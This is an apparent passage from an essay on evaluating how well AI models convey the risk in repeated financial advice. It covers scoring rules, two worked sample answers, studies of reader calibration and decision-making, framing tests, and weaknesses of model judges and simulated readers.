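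The CRPS is weak at testing how well an answer conveys rare bad results, which a user with limited savings cares about most. If an answer gave the true distribution except that every losing series broke even, its average CRPS would rise by only 9 pence. The Brier score is hardly better. An answer that gives a zero chance of an overall loss scores 0.0168 on average, compared with 0.0165 for one that gives the true 1.7%. A third proper rule, the *logarithmic score*, is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so the penalty is infinite if a loss occurs after the forecaster said it was impossible.

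Bracher and colleagues show that the choice of scoring rule can decide which forecast ranks higher. In one example, the actual count is 190, and one forecast has a mean of 60 while a narrower one has a mean of 80. The first ranks higher on the logarithmic score because it gave 190 a slightly higher probability, but the second ranks higher on a score based on ranges because it was closer. Bracher and colleagues suggest that the logarithmic score may suit cases where a single misguided forecast has severe consequences. The true chances of a loss and of ruin are known in this test, so the tester can also compare the stated chances with them directly.

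A score for final results also ignores the order of successes and failures, so the tester should grade statements about that order separately, for instance by applying the Brier score to the stated chance of five failures in a row. If failures cluster and the true chance is 90%, an answer of 46% scores 0.28 on average instead of the best possible 0.09.

### Two sample answers

Suppose two models reply to the basic question.

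**Answer A:** "Yes. These recommendations work 60% of the time, so you can expect to be about £2,000 ahead after 100 of them."

**Answer B:** "Yes, if you can leave the money alone until the end. On average you'd gain £2,000. About 8 in 10 such series end between £800 and £3,200 up, and about 2 in 100 end in an overall loss. Bad runs are common, and 46 in 100 series include at least five failures in a row, which would cost you £500. This assumes that the 60% is reliable and that one failure doesn't make the next more likely."

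In the table, A's £2,000 is scored as a range of zero width and as a distribution with one value. B's CRPS is based on an assumed bell curve centred on £2,000 that matches the stated range. The scores are averages over all possible series, and lower is better.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Truth or best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a recommendation succeeds | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Central 80% range | not stated | £800 to £3,200 | £800 to £3,200 |
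| Chance of an overall loss | not stated | 2 in 100 | 1.7% |
| Chance of five failures in a row | not stated | 46 in 100 | 46% |
| Assumptions | none | reliable rate, independence | reliable rate, independence |
| Brier score for one recommendation | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Interval score | £7,800 | £3,430 | £3,430 |
| CRPS | £780 | £553 | £552 |

A test that scored only the stated probability would give both answers full marks. Answer A's £2,000 is also correct as an average, so a fact-checker would find no error.

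Now suppose the advisor's rate in the question is equally likely to be 50% or 70%, and the models reply with the same words.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score for one recommendation | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Interval score | £20,100 | £11,500 | £6,700 |
| CRPS | £2,010 | £1,550 | £1,270 |

B still scores better than A, but its range is far too narrow and its "2 in 100" should be 23 in 100. The sentence about assumptions doesn't correct these errors, because the user has just said that one of the assumptions is false. B could be more dangerous than A for this user because it is polished and gives a specific but wrong figure to rely on. The basic question alone would not have revealed the problem.

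### What readers take from the answer

An answer can contain the right figures and still mislead its reader. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to measure this. It defines a model as *linguistically calibrated* if people who read its text can make calibrated forecasts about related questions. The model can express its confidence in numbers, in words or by listing alternatives, because the definition concerns the readers' forecasts.

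In their setup, a model writes a paragraph on a topic, and a reader then answers a question about that topic by dividing probability among possible answers. A doctor might read a model's clinical note, for example, and give condition A 20% and condition B 80%. Band and colleagues used this to train Llama 2 7B, a small open model, in two stages:

1. They sampled many paragraphs on each topic and had a larger model merge them into one, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. Llama 2 then learned to write such paragraphs directly.
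2. They rewarded the model with the logarithm of the probability that a simulated reader gave to the correct answer. This is a proper score, so the model earned most by writing text that led the reader to an honest forecast.

The trained model writes sentences such as "I think with 50% likelihood that he has designed cars for teams like Williams". Both human and simulated readers made much better calibrated forecasts from its text than from the text of a version trained only to be factually correct, and accuracy was as good or better. The gains carried over to science and biomedical questions, and to biographies of 500 people, a task the model had not been trained on. Its readers were about as well calibrated as readers of GPT-4's text, although GPT-4 got far more facts right.

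Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, account for readers interpreting the same words differently. They represent a sentence's confidence as the distribution of probabilities that different readers would assign, with several language models standing in for the readers. Their method adjusts the average towards the model's real accuracy, looks up phrases that produce the adjusted distribution and rewrites the answer with them. Across five open models, this improved calibration by up to 58% on familiar kinds of question. Their measure of the mismatch between confidence and accuracy also penalises a wrong answer more when readers agree that it sounds confident. In one comparison, confident wrong answers scored 2.9 when readers agreed closely and 0.5 when they didn't.

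Both papers deal with questions that have one correct answer, so testing advice requires changing what the reader predicts. After reading an answer, people would state the chance of an overall loss, the chance of five failures in a row and the stake they would choose. The tester knows the true chances and can score every estimate against them. Individual estimates matter as well as the average, because if half the readers of B say 0% and the other half say 3.4%, the average of 1.7% is correct even though every reader is wrong.

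Marking the stake is harder, because cautious and bold people should choose differently. One solution is to ask readers beforehand for the highest chance of ruin they would accept. If the rate is known to be 60%, a reader with £3,000 who says 2% can stake up to £300 at a time, which carries a 1.7% chance of ruin. Staking £600 would be a mistake by that reader's own standard, because it carries a 13% chance. If the rate could be 50% or 70%, even £300 is too much.

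*The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023) suggests judging readers by comparing them with an ideal reader who uses information perfectly. Suppose half the questions have a firm rate and half an uncertain one, so the true chance of an overall loss is 1.7% or 23%. An ideal reader who knows only this mix and sees "60%" every time can do no better than answer about 12%, for an average Brier score of 0.108 (lower is better). An ideal reader who learns which case applies scores 0.097. If real readers of a model's answers score 0.1025, the answers conveyed about half of the available information. People who misjudge the arithmetic could score worse than 0.108, in which case they would have done better to ignore the advice and answer 12% every time.

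### Calibrated figures and poor decisions

Reader tests are also necessary because a calibrated figure doesn't guarantee a good decision. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, had 703 people play a card game with AI help. In each round, a program drew one card from a pile of 65 red and black cards. Players saw 21 of the cards and guessed the colour of the drawn card. They then saw the AI's probability that it was red and could change their guess.

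The AI's probabilities were perfectly calibrated by design, but the researchers controlled which 21 cards the players saw. In the first group, piles with more red cards than the AI's figure suggested tended to look blacker than they were, and piles with fewer tended to look redder. The second group saw a fair sample, and the third saw cards that exaggerated the true difference. When a player's first guess was not the best one, the second and third groups reached the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than the first. Recalibrating the AI's figures separately for different levels of the players' confidence helped the first group by only about 2 points.

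An advisor's users also have their own impressions. Someone may feel sure about shares in companies they know, and the 60% may be least accurate for those shares. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) shows theoretically that people can more efficiently learn the best way to use an AI's confidence when it is perfectly aligned with their own.

People also don't take stated probabilities at face value. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025), some participants saw rain forecasts and said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity, while others judged loan applications. For the rain forecasts, standard recalibration cut the model's calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008, but this alone was not enough to bring people's decisions closer to its predictions. An adjustment for the way people seem to distort probabilities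 did bring them closer. If people treat 90% as if it were 80%, the system displays 90% when its estimate is 80%. Reported trust didn't differ between the versions.

That correction would be a bad idea for repeated advice. With the values Nizri and colleagues used, a true 60% would appear as about 71%. A user who took the 71% literally and staked the Kelly fraction would put 43% of their wealth on each recommendation, and their wealth would typically shrink because the true rate is only 60%. The study measured how closely decisions followed the predictions, and people can lose money even when they follow them closely.

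Asking readers about an answer can't replace observing the decisions they make with it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave people AI answers that were right 60% of the time, with different kinds of support. On visual puzzles, people rated probabilities for each possible answer as the clearest support, but they were not significantly more accurate with them than with the AI's answer alone. On logic questions from a law school admission test, people who saw probabilities got 47% right, compared with 72.5% for those who saw the model's written explanation. In an earlier experiment with 27 people, explanations raised confidence but not accuracy. Each comparison group had only 20 people, and none of the tasks involved repeated bets.

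### Equivalent wordings

The fifth step is to ask the same question in different words. "60% succeed" becomes "40% fail" or "6 in 10 succeed", and "100 recommendations" becomes "two a week for 50 weeks". Zhang and colleagues found that wording a question in terms of gains or losses often changed a model's recommendation, and their method can be used here too. The tester should compare the extracted figures as well as the recommendation, since the recommendation could be "yes" every time while the estimated chance of an overall loss changes from 1% to 10%.

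Some variation in a model's answers is unrelated to wording, so the tester should ask each version several times and compare the average difference between wordings with the average difference between repeats of one wording. Zhang and colleagues also calculated their margins of error by resampling whole scenarios, because answers to different wordings of one scenario are not independent evidence. Four wordings of 144 questions should not be counted as 576 independent questions.

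A model that replies "It works 60% of the time" to every version of a question is perfectly stable but conveys no spread, so stability means little by itself. The tester should report stability alongside the other scores instead of averaging them together.

### Ways the test can fail

A test that gives credit for figures encourages models to supply them even when the question doesn't support them. If a question doesn't mention independence, "46 in 100" for the losing streak is a guess, because clustered failures could raise it to 90 in 100. The test would catch this if it counted a figure only when it holds in every situation that fits the question and the answer's stated assumptions. Answer B passes because it states its assumptions. Without its last sentence, the same figures would fail on a question that didn't mention independence.

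Models may also learn to pad answers with every figure they can calculate. The one-off questions catch the obvious cases. For longer answers, the tester can delete one sentence at a time and give each shortened version to new readers. If their estimates and stakes are as good as those of readers who saw the full answer, the deleted sentence was padding for that question. This takes many readers, so it is more practical to test a sample of answers than all of them.

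Language models can be unreliable judges of which of two answers describes the risk better, although using them would be cheaper. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that Gemini and Llama models tended to prefer answers lengthened with filler, while Claude leaned towards shorter ones and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found almost no link between length and verdict across 21 judges, but it studied ordinary differences in length, not added filler. The first result is more relevant here because padding is the bigger threat.

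Norman and colleagues also show that a judge can be consistent and wrong. Qwen 3 8B gave nearly the same verdicts when asked again, but it favoured one position on the page about 69% of the time, whichever answer was there. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on one benchmark and twentieth on another. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found that newer or larger judges were not reliably better. They also found that polling one judge repeatedly adds little when its errors are correlated, just as placing 100 bets on the same event is no safer than placing one.

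In work by Kirchhof and colleagues on summaries of a model's possible answers, a model judge almost always told good summaries from bad ones. But when the worse summary was accurate and only left out some possibilities, the judge picked the better one just 48% of the time. Answer A is also accurate but leaves out some possibilities. A program that compares figures with known correct values avoids this problem, which is why the model in the second step only fills in a form.

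**Simulated readers who do the arithmetic.** Models may be poor stand-ins for human readers in the fourth step, because they are much better than people at working out the chance of an overall loss from the "60%" and "100" in Answer A. Band and colleagues found that simulated readers closely matched human ones, but their readers mostly had to find confidence statements in a text.

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (*Mind the (DH) Gap!*, 2026) gave 20 models and 360 people the same choices between gambles. The choices of leading reasoning models had a correlation of 0.86 or more with those of an ideal agent who maximises the expected payoff. People's choices had a correlation of 0.14, though the researchers had chosen gambles on which people tend to depart from that ideal. More conversational models without this kind of reasoning were not good substitutes for people either. Of the leading models,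 Claude Haiku 4.5 matched people most closely, with a correlation of 0.42. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) likewise warns against replacing human participants with models.

If the reader is a reasoning model, Answer A could score as well as Answer B because the model would fill in what A leaves out. The main comparison therefore needs human readers. If their estimates of the chance of a loss have a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, detecting a 5-point difference between two answers takes about 140 readers per answer.

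Models could still help to screen early versions if they can be made to rely only on what the text says. Band and colleagues told their readers to ignore what they already knew, and a tester could similarly tell a model not to calculate. The tester could then use Answer A to check whether the instruction worked. Answer A doesn't state the chance of an overall loss, so a model that reports a figure close to 1.7% has calculated it.
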